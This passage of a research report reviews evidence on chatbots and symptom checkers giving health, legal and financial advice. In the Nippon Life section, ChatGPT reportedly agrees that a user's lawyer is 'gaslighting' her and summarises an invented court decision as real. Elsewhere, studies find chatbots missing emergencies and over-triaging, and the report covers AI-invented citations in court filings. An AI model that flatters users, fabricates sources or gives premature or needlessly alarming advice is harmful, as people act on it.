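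| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 15 of 24 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 33 of 64 (52%) | 8 of 48 (17%) | 48 of 96 (50%) | 10 of 48 (21%) |

The free answers were more cautious than a reader would infer from the 50% figure, although that figure looks like a replication of the original result. All 48 verdicts that fell short were a C. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient had no way to check. A judge who has to reduce that advice to one letter may well choose C. When the models had to choose the letter themselves, they chose D every time.

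Format can also push the result the other way. In an earlier experiment with an asthma case the team had written, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered answer, and in all 25 when it could use its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 with lettered answers to 25 of 25 in its own words. Two Claude models got it right every time in both formats.

The doctors did not agree either. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team reviewed a sample of the free answers without seeing the judges' letters and rated 20 of 23 as safe. The physician also did not agree that the asthma case clearly needed the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues had based their label for that case on asthma guidelines.

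Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that ChatGPT Health, in its first week, repeatedly told patients in a worsening asthma attack that they could wait a day or two, but not that it misses half of all emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the measured rate can triple when only the format changes, so it is not a stable property of current models. They acknowledge that they cannot attribute the whole difference to scoring, because the models wrote a new response in each format and may have given different advice. Their study also does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, and the six models they tested fell short in most runs of the symptoms-only asthma vignette, whatever the format.

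Their defence of the free answers works only if the patient reads to the end, has a ketone meter and follows a plan with several conditions. The Oxford participants often did not use a correct suggestion that was already on the screen, so advice like this may protect people less than doctors reading it would expect.

### Answering before asking

Chatbots often give advice when they should first ask a question, which is one reason doctors judge some of their answers unsafe. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, collected 222 questions of the kind people type into search engines, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" Between September and December 2024, they put each question to the public versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama. Physicians rated the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot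 had written them. They found problems in 22% of Claude's answers and 43% of Llama's, with the other two in between. They judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, meaning that they could harm someone who acted on them, compared with 13% each for GPT-4o and Llama.

Only one physician rated the answers to each question, and another might have rated them differently. These models are also as old as the ones in the Oxford trial. Some of the advice was fine for most people but dangerous for a few. For example, salty broth is a reasonable suggestion for a sick adult but could harm a week-old baby, and a chatbot that doesn't ask the patient's age could suggest it for either.

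Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested newer models on this directly in *CARE-BENCH*. They rebuilt 500 cases from real and mock consultations and patients' questions, and revealed each patient's information in up to three steps. Each step has one right response: ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care. They tested 11 models on 269 steps held back for testing. The main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100 and averages performance across the four responses, so a model cannot do well by always recommending a doctor.

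The models scored between 31 and 50 when they received only the patient's words, and between 47 and 63 with a short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do. When the right response was to ask for more information, they did so only 19% of the time without the instruction and 34% with it. Their most common mistake was recommending a routine appointment too soon. They did better once the patient had revealed everything, choosing the right response 74% of the time with the instruction.

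The instruction mostly made the models more cautious. GPT-5.5, for example, missed fewer urgent cases with it (10% compared with 16%), but recommended seeing a professional more often when that was unnecessary or premature (57% compared with 43%).

The test has some weaknesses. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and sorted the models' answers into the four categories, although human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with it 85% to 95% of the time. A length limit may also have cut off the end of about 9% of the answers, where chatbots tend to put their questions.

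In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four short scripts in which a patient opens with a vague message, and ran them in July 2026 on models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. One script began "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The patient was an insulin user who had skipped a dose and might have ketoacidosis, but none of the three models asked about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply.

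Adding a short instruction to ask questions first reduced the number of premature replies from 9 to 0. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines. The test used only four scripts, so it illustrates the problem without measuring it, but it fits the SymptomAI result. Developers can easily make a chatbot ask more questions, but it is harder to make it ask the right ones.

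### Other emergencies, and too much caution

In other tests, chatbots missed far fewer emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on 112 vignettes, which were written with the help of a language model and all checked by a psychiatrist. The chatbots rated the case as less urgent than it was in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), but still recommended care within 24 to 48 hours each time. They often identified that the patient was deteriorating badly but treated the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason not to call the case an emergency.

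Nearly all the other errors were too cautious, with 763 of 786 wrong answers (97%) more urgent than the right one. The chatbots did worst on patients who needed an assessment within a week, getting only 20% of these cases right. This may be partly because psychiatric triage is uncertain, since pairs of clinicians who rated the same vignette agreed only 63% of the time.

These messages also contained every fact relevant to triage and had a median length of 564 words, while many people type only a line or two. So 5.5% is probably close to the best these chatbots can do, and it is weak evidence of how they would do with someone who mentions only that they haven't slept for four days.

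Products differed more in a test of newer models on respiratory questions. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk questions (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 in 11 (22%).

Overall accuracy scores are even harder to compare, because they depend on the mix of cases. Six models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reached 89% on 50 vignettes, but 25 of those cases needed the emergency department immediately, so a program that sent everyone there would have scored 50%. Few people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms are having an emergency, and a tool that errs towards caution would score much lower on their cases.

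### What would people have done without a chatbot?

A rate of missed emergencies doesn't show whether a chatbot does harm. Suppose 100 people have an asthma attack that needs hospital treatment, and the chatbot sends 50 of them. If 60 would have gone without it, the chatbot has kept 10 people away, but if only 30 would have gone, it has sent 20 more. Its rate of missed emergencies is 50% in both cases.

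Laypeople are not very good at triage either. Kopka and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on self-triage by symptom apps, language models and laypeople. According to Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, the review found moderate and variable accuracy in all three groups and recommends judging such tools by use case and user group. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 versions of ChatGPT ten times each on 45 vignettes. The best version got 78% right. Newer versions were no better overall than older ones and only slightly outperformed laypeople. Taking the least urgent of several answers to the same vignette improved accuracy by four points, another sign that the models lean towards caution.

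These comparisons test a layperson against a model that reads the vignette itself, but in practice the layperson uses the model. Only the Oxford trial compared people using a chatbot with similar people who had none. Simpler versions of that comparison are inexpensive to run. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* (Simmich, Ross and Russell, 2025) compared Microsoft's Copilot with an ordinary Google search among 97 adults in Queensland, though their task was finding their way around the health system, not judging symptoms.

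The right comparison also depends on who is asking. For someone with a good GP and an appointment tomorrow, the right comparison is the GP. For the young adults who told KFF that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, the alternative may be a search engine, a relative or nothing. In Britain, it could be the NHS symptom checker. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a pilot with ten vignettes, compared that checker with ChatGPT and Gemini. The two chatbots identified all five emergencies but were sometimes too cautious about the other cases. The pilot was too small to show which tool is better, and no patients took part.

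A better trial would follow people with real symptoms, some with a chatbot and some without, and record where they sought care and how they fared. It would have to be large, because emergencies are rare, and the researchers would need a way to step in when a participant was in danger. The control group would also be hard to keep free of AI, because many searches now return an AI-written summary. Few did when the Oxford team collected their data in 2024.

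## Is the same thing happening with legal and financial advice?

People also ask chatbots for legal and financial advice. Researchers have measured this less thoroughly than health use, and have barely tested how well ordinary people do with the answers. However, bad legal advice often ends up in public court filings that judges read, which is a source of evidence that medicine lacks.

### How many people ask

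The best survey on the use of AI for legal advice covered 3,287 people across the UK and was run between December 2025 and January 2026 by the legal charity JUSTICE and a research group called the Administrative Fairness Lab. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 of them had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had used an AI chatbot for "help, information, or advice" about it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies, so their respondents are probably more comfortable with technology than most people.

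The *Survey* by Rev, which sells transcription software, found a much higher figure, with 65% of Americans saying they had used a chatbot for legal purposes. Legal purposes could include asking what a clause in a lease means, which many people would not call getting help with a dispute.

JUSTICE also asked chatbot users to share their conversations, and 77 did. They asked about faulty goods, tenancy deposits, evictions, dismissal and debt. One person had heard from a bailiff about council tax on a home they had left months earlier, and wanted a script for the phone call. Several asked the chatbot to check up on their own solicitor.

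As with health, most users treated the chatbot as an extra source. Only 6% relied on it alone, and they consulted 3.7 sources on average, compared with 1.9 for other people with a dispute. But a smaller share of them had sought advice from a solicitor (33.9% compared with 44.6%). Some may have skipped the solicitor because of the chatbot, while others may have had smaller disputes or less money.

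The figures for financial advice are less precise. Lloyds Banking Group estimated in late 2025 that more than 28 million British adults used AI to help manage their finances, but this includes budgeting as well as investing, and the bank was preparing to launch its own AI assistant. Americans seem more accepting of financial advice from AI than of legal advice. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 US adults in April, 39% accepted AI offering advice on investments and finance and 34% objected, while 27% accepted it offering personalised legal advice and 45% objected.

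### How good are the answers?

No published study seems to have repeated the Oxford trial, in which some people were given a chatbot and others used their usual sources, with legal or financial problems. Most existing tests resemble medical exams. DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America* reports that in October 2025 ChatGPT scored 80% on a legal research test by the benchmarking company Vals AI, while lawyers scored 71% on the same questions. The medical results give good reason to doubt that a tenant typing two lines about an eviction would get answers that good.

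People may also find it hard to tell when an answer is wrong. *AI in Legal Services* (Keating and Gosling, 2026), a report for the body that oversees legal regulators in England and Wales, cites evidence that consumers sometimes trust chatbots as much as lawyers, or more. Chatbots can also miss mistakes in the question. In 2025 the British consumer group Which? asked several AI tools how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance (the amount people can put into tax-free accounts). The allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not point this out.

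The largest body of evidence on errors comes from courts. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found, or implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations to cases that do not exist. By spring 2026 he had identified 1,522 worldwide. On 12 October the legal technology company Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries, of which 587 involved a lawyer. About 20 named neither a lawyer nor a self-represented person, which leaves nearly 900, or three in five, involving people who represented themselves.

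More cases of AI hallucinations by lawyers are coming to light, either because more lawyers are making the mistake or because judges are getting better at catching it. An analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2025) found 114 American cases involving lawyers in October 2025. A federal appeals court put the number at 239 in February 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). The counts may not use quite the same definitions, but a fivefold rise in a year is too large for that to explain.

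Using a lawyer clearly doesn't prevent this error, but courts do punish lawyers for it. In March 2026 a federal court in Alabama publicly reprimanded a lawyer who had used ChatGPT, removed the lawyer from the case, imposed a penalty of $35,603 and notified the bar. Judges are more lenient with the public. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reported that New York's state judges had not imposed large fines on non-lawyers. But people who represent themselves can still lose their cases. In April 2026 an Oregon appeals court dismissed a self-represented person's challenge to a state utility commission decision because the filing cited invented cases.

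These counts do not give an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. They also cover only the errors that are easiest to find. Anyone can look up a citation, but if a chatbot wrongly tells someone to reject a fair settlement, a judge is unlikely to hear about it.

### Unlicensed practice of law

American states reserve legal work for licensed lawyers, and anyone else who does it for another person commits unlicensed practice. Illinois defines legal work broadly, including the preparation of court papers and legal documents and, in general, all advice to clients on matters connected with the law. People may represent themselves, but a friend without a licence may not draft their filings (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*).

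These rules have not always been so strict. In 1842, New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law. In 1841, the Illinois Supreme Court had defended its own state's restrictions as protecting people from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Illinois also banned corporations from providing legal services in 1917, after companies had begun competing with lawyers for work outside the courtroom. The rules therefore probably protected lawyers' income as well as the public.

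England and Wales reserve much less legal work for regulated professionals. Conducting litigation is reserved, for example, but anyone may give general legal advice. A chatbot that explains a tenant's rights in London therefore breaks no licensing rule, but the tenant has none of the protections that come with using a solicitor.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A lawsuit in federal court in Chicago is among the first over whether a chatbot's maker can be guilty of unlicensed practice. According to the complaint by Nippon Life (2026), an American insurer owned by a Japanese group, Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim for disability benefits in January 2024 and gave up the right to sue over it again. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the case, and he told her it was impossible. Nippon Life says she then uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and the chatbot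 answered that he was.

Dela Torre dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion, drafted with ChatGPT, to reopen the case. The judge refused three weeks later, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason" to do so. Dela Torre then added Nippon to a second lawsuit and filed 44 motions and similar documents in it. One of her filings cited a court decision that Nippon could not find. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about it, the chatbot summarised the decision as if it were real.

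Nippon sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026 for interfering with the settlement contract, assisting an abuse of the court process, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, it argued that ChatGPT is not a person and does not practise law, that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself and use a tool to do so, and that users agree not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. It also argued that a system which predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require. Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the system and is responsible for its product. Nippon also cited OpenAI's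 own report on AI agents that had hacked another company, in which OpenAI described the agents as "knowing" certain facts.

The case was still pending on 9 October, and no ruling on OpenAI's motion seems to have followed.

The licensing claim may be the weakest of the three. Kalish notes that the 1917 ban on corporations practising law is the obvious fit, but Nippon sued under the older law, which Illinois wrote for unlicensed individuals. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the other claims are more promising because a court could accept them without deciding that software can practise law. But by Nippon's own account, a defendant interferes with a contract only if it knows about the contract and intentionally induces the breach. No OpenAI employee took part in the conversation, so Nippon has to show that what a user types into ChatGPT counts as OpenAI's knowledge.

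The user's opponent is seeking compensation here. Dela Torre had already received correct advice from a professional, and the chatbot helped her reject it. Unlike a bad answer about a headache, which mostly harms the person who asked, a bad legal answer can also run up costs for the other side and take up the court's time.

### The DoNotPay order

DoNotPay, a subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, charged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features. The final order, which the commissioners approved 5–0 on 16 January 2025, requires the company to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The FTC says the company also needs adequate proof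 before it can market the service as a match for a human lawyer. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reported that the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

The order penalizes DoNotPay for a claim about its product, and the company may still generate legal documents. The agency has much less basis to act against a company that never calls its chatbot a lawyer, even if that chatbot writes the same letter.

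### Where financial information becomes regulated advice

In Britain, anyone may explain to a saver what an index fund is, but a business that recommends a particular fund as suitable for her is giving regulated advice and needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). For unauthorised businesses, even commenting on the merits of buying a specific investment can count as regulated advice. EU law uses a similar idea of a personal recommendation. In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people whose business is advising others on securities for pay, but excludes genuine publishers. In 1985 the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to newsletters that gave every reader the same advice.

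She could take her question to a licensed automated adviser, or robo-adviser. Before recommending anything, it must find out her income, debts and investing experience, when she will need the money and how much she could afford to lose. It must not recommend investing if her answers show that this would be unsuitable. The firm has to keep records, and she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. American robo-advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must act in the client's best interest.

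If she asks a general-purpose chatbot instead, it may name a fund in its first reply without asking whether she has credit card debt, much as chatbots often give medical advice too early. The law requires a licensed financial adviser to ask first.

On a plain reading, a chatbot that takes in a user's circumstances and names a fund is doing what an adviser does. No court seems to have decided whether its maker is also carrying on the business of advice. Makers can argue that they sell a general tool and that they warn users in their terms not to treat its output as professional advice.

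Regulators have mostly warned the public and reminded firms they already supervise of their duties. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) told investment firms in May 2024 that their existing duties apply in full when they use AI. In March 2025 it warned investors that public AI tools can be wrong or out of date and have no obligation to act in their best interest. The FCA has said it does not plan special rules for AI, and has let banks test AI tools with its support. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 in March 2024 for false claims about their use of AI. In June 2025 it withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive technology.

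### How the risks differ from those in health

Bad triage advice can become apparent within hours. With legal advice, the delay depends on the error. Dela Torre got her answer from the judge in three weeks, but a tenant who wrongly believes a court letter needs no reply may find out only when the bailiffs arrive. Financial errors can stay hidden longest. Someone who chooses the wrong pension at 45 may not notice until 67, and even then may struggle to tell bad advice from bad luck in the markets.

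Financial losses are easier to reverse than damage to health, provided that someone is required to pay. The ombudsman can make an authorised firm compensate its client, but a chatbot user has no equivalent remedy. Some financial and legal decisions are also practically final. Few people who give up a guaranteed workplace pension for a cash sum can return to it, which is why British law requires them to take advice from an authorised adviser first if the pension is worth more than £30,000. Courts can sometimes set aside a judgment against someone who failed to respond, but a case dismissed "with prejudice", as Dela Torre's was, normally cannot be refiled.

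Finance has the best approved alternative, since robo-advisers have operated under licence for years. Regulators supervise how these firms behave but do not test every answer before launch, so a robo-adviser is not necessarily validated in the sense used for UpDoc, the insulin app. Robo-advisers also handle little beyond investing, so they would not help someone choose which of four debts to pay first. Law has fewer approved options. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, a firm that uses AI to recover small debts, with named solicitors answerable for its work. A review described in the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* found almost no standards written for consumer legal AI, and 58% of the standards that did exist were non-binding guidance.

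### People who have no adviser

The best argument for letting people use chatbots this way is that many would otherwise get no help. About 32% of adults in England and Wales with a legal problem receive no professional support, according to the Legal Services Board. *Responsible Use Of AI Could Bridge The Justice Gap* (Hagan and Groff, 2024) cites an American estimate that people on low incomes get no help, or too little, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Only about 9% of British adults received professional financial advice in the year to May 2024. To try to narrow that gap within the regulated system, the FCA has since April 2026 allowed authorised firms to offer "targeted support", meaning suggestions designed for groups of customers in similar circumstances, without a full individual assessment.

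Some people who would once have given up on a claim now go to court. FindLaw describes a study that found an increase in self-represented civil cases in American federal courts, with docket entries in such cases up more than 158% compared with before AI. The study also found signs of AI writing in 18% of a sample of complaints from 2026. County court claims in England and Wales rose 30% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, though JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) notes that recovery from the pandemic may explain part of the rise.

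More lawsuits could mean that people with good claims are now bringing them, or that chatbots are encouraging hopeless ones. *The New Pro Se* (2026) raises the possibility that AI is changing who turns a grievance into a lawsuit. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how often these new claimants win, and how much defendants and courts spend on the cases they lose.

The argument that chatbots widen access to advice is also weaker for the people it is mainly about. JUSTICE found that chatbot users were younger, more likely to be male and in work, and already consulting more sources than other people with legal problems. Chatbots can still help people who have nowhere else to turn. Someone who needs a solicitor's email put into plain English, or a firmer letter to a landlord about a deposit, can get it in seconds and can usually see whether the letter says what they meant. Relying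 on a chatbot to decide whether to accept a settlement is much riskier, and the people with nobody else to ask are also the least able to check the answer.

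## What happened when online symptom checkers spread before they were tested?

Before chatbots, symptom checkers gave the public medical advice ahead of the evidence. They did so from the early 2010s, first as websites and then as phone apps. By July 2015 some fifty million people were using them, according to Wyatt's editorial *Fifty million people use computerised self triage* (2015). The same issue of the BMJ carried the first large audit of whether the tools worked.

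### How a symptom checker reaches its advice

A symptom checker's fixed questions usually cover the user's age, sex and main complaint. In *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021) timed twelve checkers, which asked 22 questions on average and took just over two minutes.

Some checkers follow simple rules. *User-Initiated Symptom Assessment With an Electronic Symptom Checker* (Liu, Koskela and Kaila, 2023) describes Omaolo, a checker owned by the Finnish state that has a separate questionnaire for each of 15 complaints. It first checks for alarm symptoms and directs users who report any of them straight to an emergency department. Otherwise, it uses the combination of answers to determine whether the person needs a professional and how soon. Omaolo gives only triage advice, not diagnoses.

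Other checkers estimate probabilities, starting from how common each condition is and adjusting the estimate after every answer. In an invented example, 10 of every 1,000 people who enter "headache" have a brain haemorrhage. Of those 10, 9 say the pain came on suddenly, as do 50 of the other 990. Reporting sudden pain therefore raises the probability of a haemorrhage from 1% to about 15% (9 out of 59). The checker does the same for every condition it covers and shows a ranked list.

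Migraine might still top that list, but a 15% chance of a haemorrhage is more than enough to justify emergency advice. Naming the most likely condition and judging urgency are separate steps, so a checker can get one right and the other wrong. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, found that when a checker put the correct diagnosis first, its triage advice was still wrong 38% of the time.

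Unlike a general-purpose chatbot, a rule-based checker gives the same advice whenever it gets the same answers, and it can use only the information its makers chose to ask for. Some checkers also exclude patients by age, a limit that chatbots lack. Ceney and colleagues could not finish 52 of their 600 attempts, mostly for this reason. These restrictions make checkers fairly easy to test, since a researcher can enter the same case into twenty of them and compare the results.

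### The first audits and NHS 111 online

*Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) tested 23 free symptom checkers on 45 patient vignettes. A third of the cases were emergencies, a third needed a doctor less urgently, and the rest needed only self-care. The checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations and among their top twenty in 58%. Their triage advice was right 57% of the time.

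The symptom checkers gave the right triage advice for 80% of emergencies but only 33% of self-care cases, because they tended to send people with minor complaints to a doctor. Accuracy also varied widely between products. The worst checker gave the right triage advice for 33% of its cases and the best for 78%.

In an editorial, Wyatt welcomed symptom checkers for people who are too shy to use a telephone service or whose speech is impaired. But Wyatt thought few doctors would want politicians to treat the tools as a cheaper substitute for out-of-hours care.

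In 2017 NHS England piloted four digital triage systems in four regions, as an online version of its 111 telephone line for urgent problems. Agreement between the systems' advice and that of clinical experts ranged from 30% to 95%. Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research to inform the new service in *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, but NHS England introduced the service before the review came out. The full report on the pilots was still unpublished when they wrote.

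Chambers and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of symptom checkers. The tools' diagnostic accuracy was generally low, and they were usually more cautious than health professionals. None of the six studies that covered safety found a problem, but they were small and mostly short, and some tested a narrow group such as university students. The reviewers warned that these results don't prove a national service with millions of users would be safe.

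In early 2020 Ceney and colleagues ran 12 checkers available in Britain on 50 vignettes, 44 of them from the 2015 audit. On average, the checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in 38% of cases and gave the right triage advice in 58%, nearly the same as five years earlier. Individual checkers ranged from 22% to 72% on diagnosis and from 36% to 90% on triage.

### Why the results vary so much

Later reviewers found a similar spread. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) covered ten studies, in which checkers put the correct diagnosis first 19% to 38% of the time, on average, and gave the right triage advice 49% to 90% of the time. *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers* (Riboli-Sasco, El-Osta and colleagues, 2023) covered 14 studies, with average triage accuracy from 27% to about 90%.

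Part of the variation comes from real differences between products. Ceney and colleagues found that checkers that asked more questions named the correct condition more often. The most accurate asked 46 on average and the least accurate fewer than 10. Asking more questions did not noticeably improve triage.

A symptom checker's measured accuracy depends heavily on the mix of illnesses in the test. WebMD, the checker researchers have tested most often, listed the correct diagnosis first for 53% of the vignettes in an Australian study but for only 3% of patients with hepatitis C in an American one. Doctors cannot diagnose hepatitis C without a blood test either, which is one reason Wallace and colleagues consider triage a fairer measure than diagnosis.

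Studies also disagree about what counts as a right answer. Ceney and colleagues' triage score is 58% if the advice has to match the guideline exactly, but 83% if advice that is too urgent also counts, on the grounds that it is safe. The 90% at the top of both reviews comes from a 2020 comparison by Gilbert and colleagues that scored safety in an even more generous way, accepting advice up to one level less urgent than it should have been. At the low end, an American study counted every patient as an emergency because they had all gone to an emergency department, though many people who go there do not need to. (The two reviews even give its result differently, as 48.8% and 45.8%.)

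Some of the testers had a stake in the result. The highest diagnostic score in Riboli-Sasco and colleagues' review was 65%, for an app called Ada. That score came from a study in which four of the five authors worked for Ada.

No single figure can describe symptom checkers as a group, but the comparison with doctors is clearer. On the vignettes from the 2015 audit, physicians put the correct diagnosis first 72% of the time, about twice as often as the checkers. The gap is smaller for triage, where human professionals also make many mistakes. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which nurses triaging patients by telephone judged the urgency correctly in 69% of cases and underestimated it in 19%. Their point about human error is fair, although some of Nguyen's team worked for companies that sell symptom checkers.

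### What happened to the people who used them?

Half of the studies in Riboli-Sasco and colleagues' review used vignettes, usually typed in by a researcher who already had all the facts. The Oxford trial later showed how much can go wrong when members of the public type to a chatbot themselves. Symptom checkers probably have the same problem to some degree, although their fixed questions should help.

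Results varied widely in studies with real patients. A Dutch app's advice matched a telephone nurse's in 81% of 126 cases, but a British tool's matched that of hospital triage nurses in only 31% of 25,333. The 31% figure measures agreement with a nurse's category and does not show whether anyone came to harm. Nguyen and colleagues describe a hospital self-triage tool that was more sensitive to serious cases than standard nurse triage but over-triaged more often.

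By 2022, tens of millions of people a year were using symptom checkers. That year, Fraser, Cohan and colleagues noted in *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* that there was little evidence on patients with urgent conditions who used one themselves. In 2024, Meer, Rahm and colleagues, in *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, still described the safety data as limited and drawn from small samples.

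Research on health outcomes was even scarcer, with only two of the studies in Chambers and colleagues' review reporting any. One was a randomised trial of a British website called Internet Doctor. People with coughs, colds and similar infections who had access to the site saw doctors less often than those without access, but they were ill for longer and had more days on which they felt moderately bad or worse.

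Supporters hoped that checkers would take pressure off surgeries and hospitals. Researchers have not been able to confirm this, and some evidence points the other way. Ceney and colleagues found that in about half of the cases where self-care was enough, the checkers recommended a health service, usually a GP. (Their broader claim, that 51% of all the advice would use extra resources, is hard to square with their own triage counts, in which only a quarter of the answers were too urgent.)

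NHS 111 online is the best test of whether an online symptom checker can replace phone calls, because so many people use it. Turner, Knowles and Simpson (2021), in *Impact of NHS 111 online on the NHS 111 telephone service*, compared telephone calls before and after its introduction at 18 of the 38 sites. For every 1,000 online contacts, calls that needed triage rose by 1.3%, a change that could be due to chance. The website had apparently not replaced the phone line, and it may have created new demand. Running both would cost more than the phone line alone unless at least 38% of callers moved online. Turner and colleagues had no control group, so they could not rule out other causes, and the service was still new when they studied it.

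NHS 111 Online has grown since. *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* reports that people completed 661,987 sessions in April 2024. About one in five ended with advice to call an ambulance or seek emergency treatment, and only 8% ended with advice on self-care. We can't tell from these totals whether the advice was too cautious, because they don't show how ill the users were.

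### Did users follow the advice?

A triage tool can only help if people act on its advice. *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers* (Pairon, Philips and Verhoeven, 2023) reports that between 57% and 67.5% of users did so. The lower figure comes from a follow-up survey in the Netherlands, where 20 of 35 respondents followed the advice. The higher figure comes from Turner and colleagues' survey of NHS 111 online users. In the same study, 88% of telephone users said they had fully followed the advice. In the following week, 31% of online users contacted no health service, compared with 16% of telephone users.

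People seem most reluctant to follow the most urgent advice. In the NHS pilots in London and Suffolk, many users who were told to call 999 or go to an emergency department said they would see a GP or look after themselves instead. Some thought the advice was excessive, and because the tools were so cautious, they were often right. But a person who has learned to discount a checker's warnings will also discount the correct ones, so over-triage may make people less safe in a way that vignettes cannot measure.

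Symptom checkers can also make people less worried. Liu and colleagues cite data on more than 150,000 uses of an online triage tool, in which over a quarter of users planned less urgent care than they had intended and one in twenty planned more urgent care. Nobody knows how many of those who lowered their plans were right to do so.

### How regulators classified them

In the European Union, software that a maker offers for diagnosis is a medical device and needs a CE mark, which shows that it meets EU requirements. But when symptom checkers spread, the rules put most of them in Class I, the lowest risk class. The makers of most Class I devices assess their own product, declare that it complies and register it with a national authority, without an outside body examining it first. Riboli-Sasco and colleagues note that regulators had not agreed on how to evaluate symptom checkers, so developers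 produced their own evidence in different ways.

Britain inherited this system from the EU. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers*, a study of how well eight checkers recognise heart attacks, found that the makers of five had registered them as Class I devices with Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The status of the other three was unclear. The terms of all eight said the checkers were "not designed to provide medical diagnosis, advice, or treatment", although they all suggested diagnoses.

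The United States reached much the same result by a different route. In 2013 the FDA announced in its guidance on mobile apps that it did not intend to enforce device rules against apps that compare a user's symptoms with a checklist, list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. Regulators call this enforcement discretion. The FDA judged the risk to be low two years before Semigran and colleagues measured how often such tools were wrong.

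A stricter EU regulation took effect in May 2021. It puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, so an independent certification body has to assess it. Great Britain had left the EU by then and did not adopt the change.

Omaolo, which carries a Class IIa mark, shows what testing in the higher class can involve. Liu and colleagues planned to compare its advice with the judgment of experienced nurses, using patients who walked into Finnish health centres, and then to add vignettes for rare and acute cases. They collected 877 usable assessments by September 2019 but did not expect to finish the analysis until 2024. Finding patients was hard even though the tool was state-owned and the clinics were willing. In the pilot, the researchers approached more than 200 people to get 50 assessments, and 29 of those who declined said their symptoms were too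 severe, so a study that recruits this way is least informative about emergencies.

### Babylon

Babylon Health, a London company founded in 2013, had the most prominent symptom checker in Britain. Its app was one of the four systems in the NHS pilots, and it also ran an NHS general practice, GP at Hand, that saw patients mainly by video. By 2021 Babylon reportedly covered 4.3 million people worldwide.

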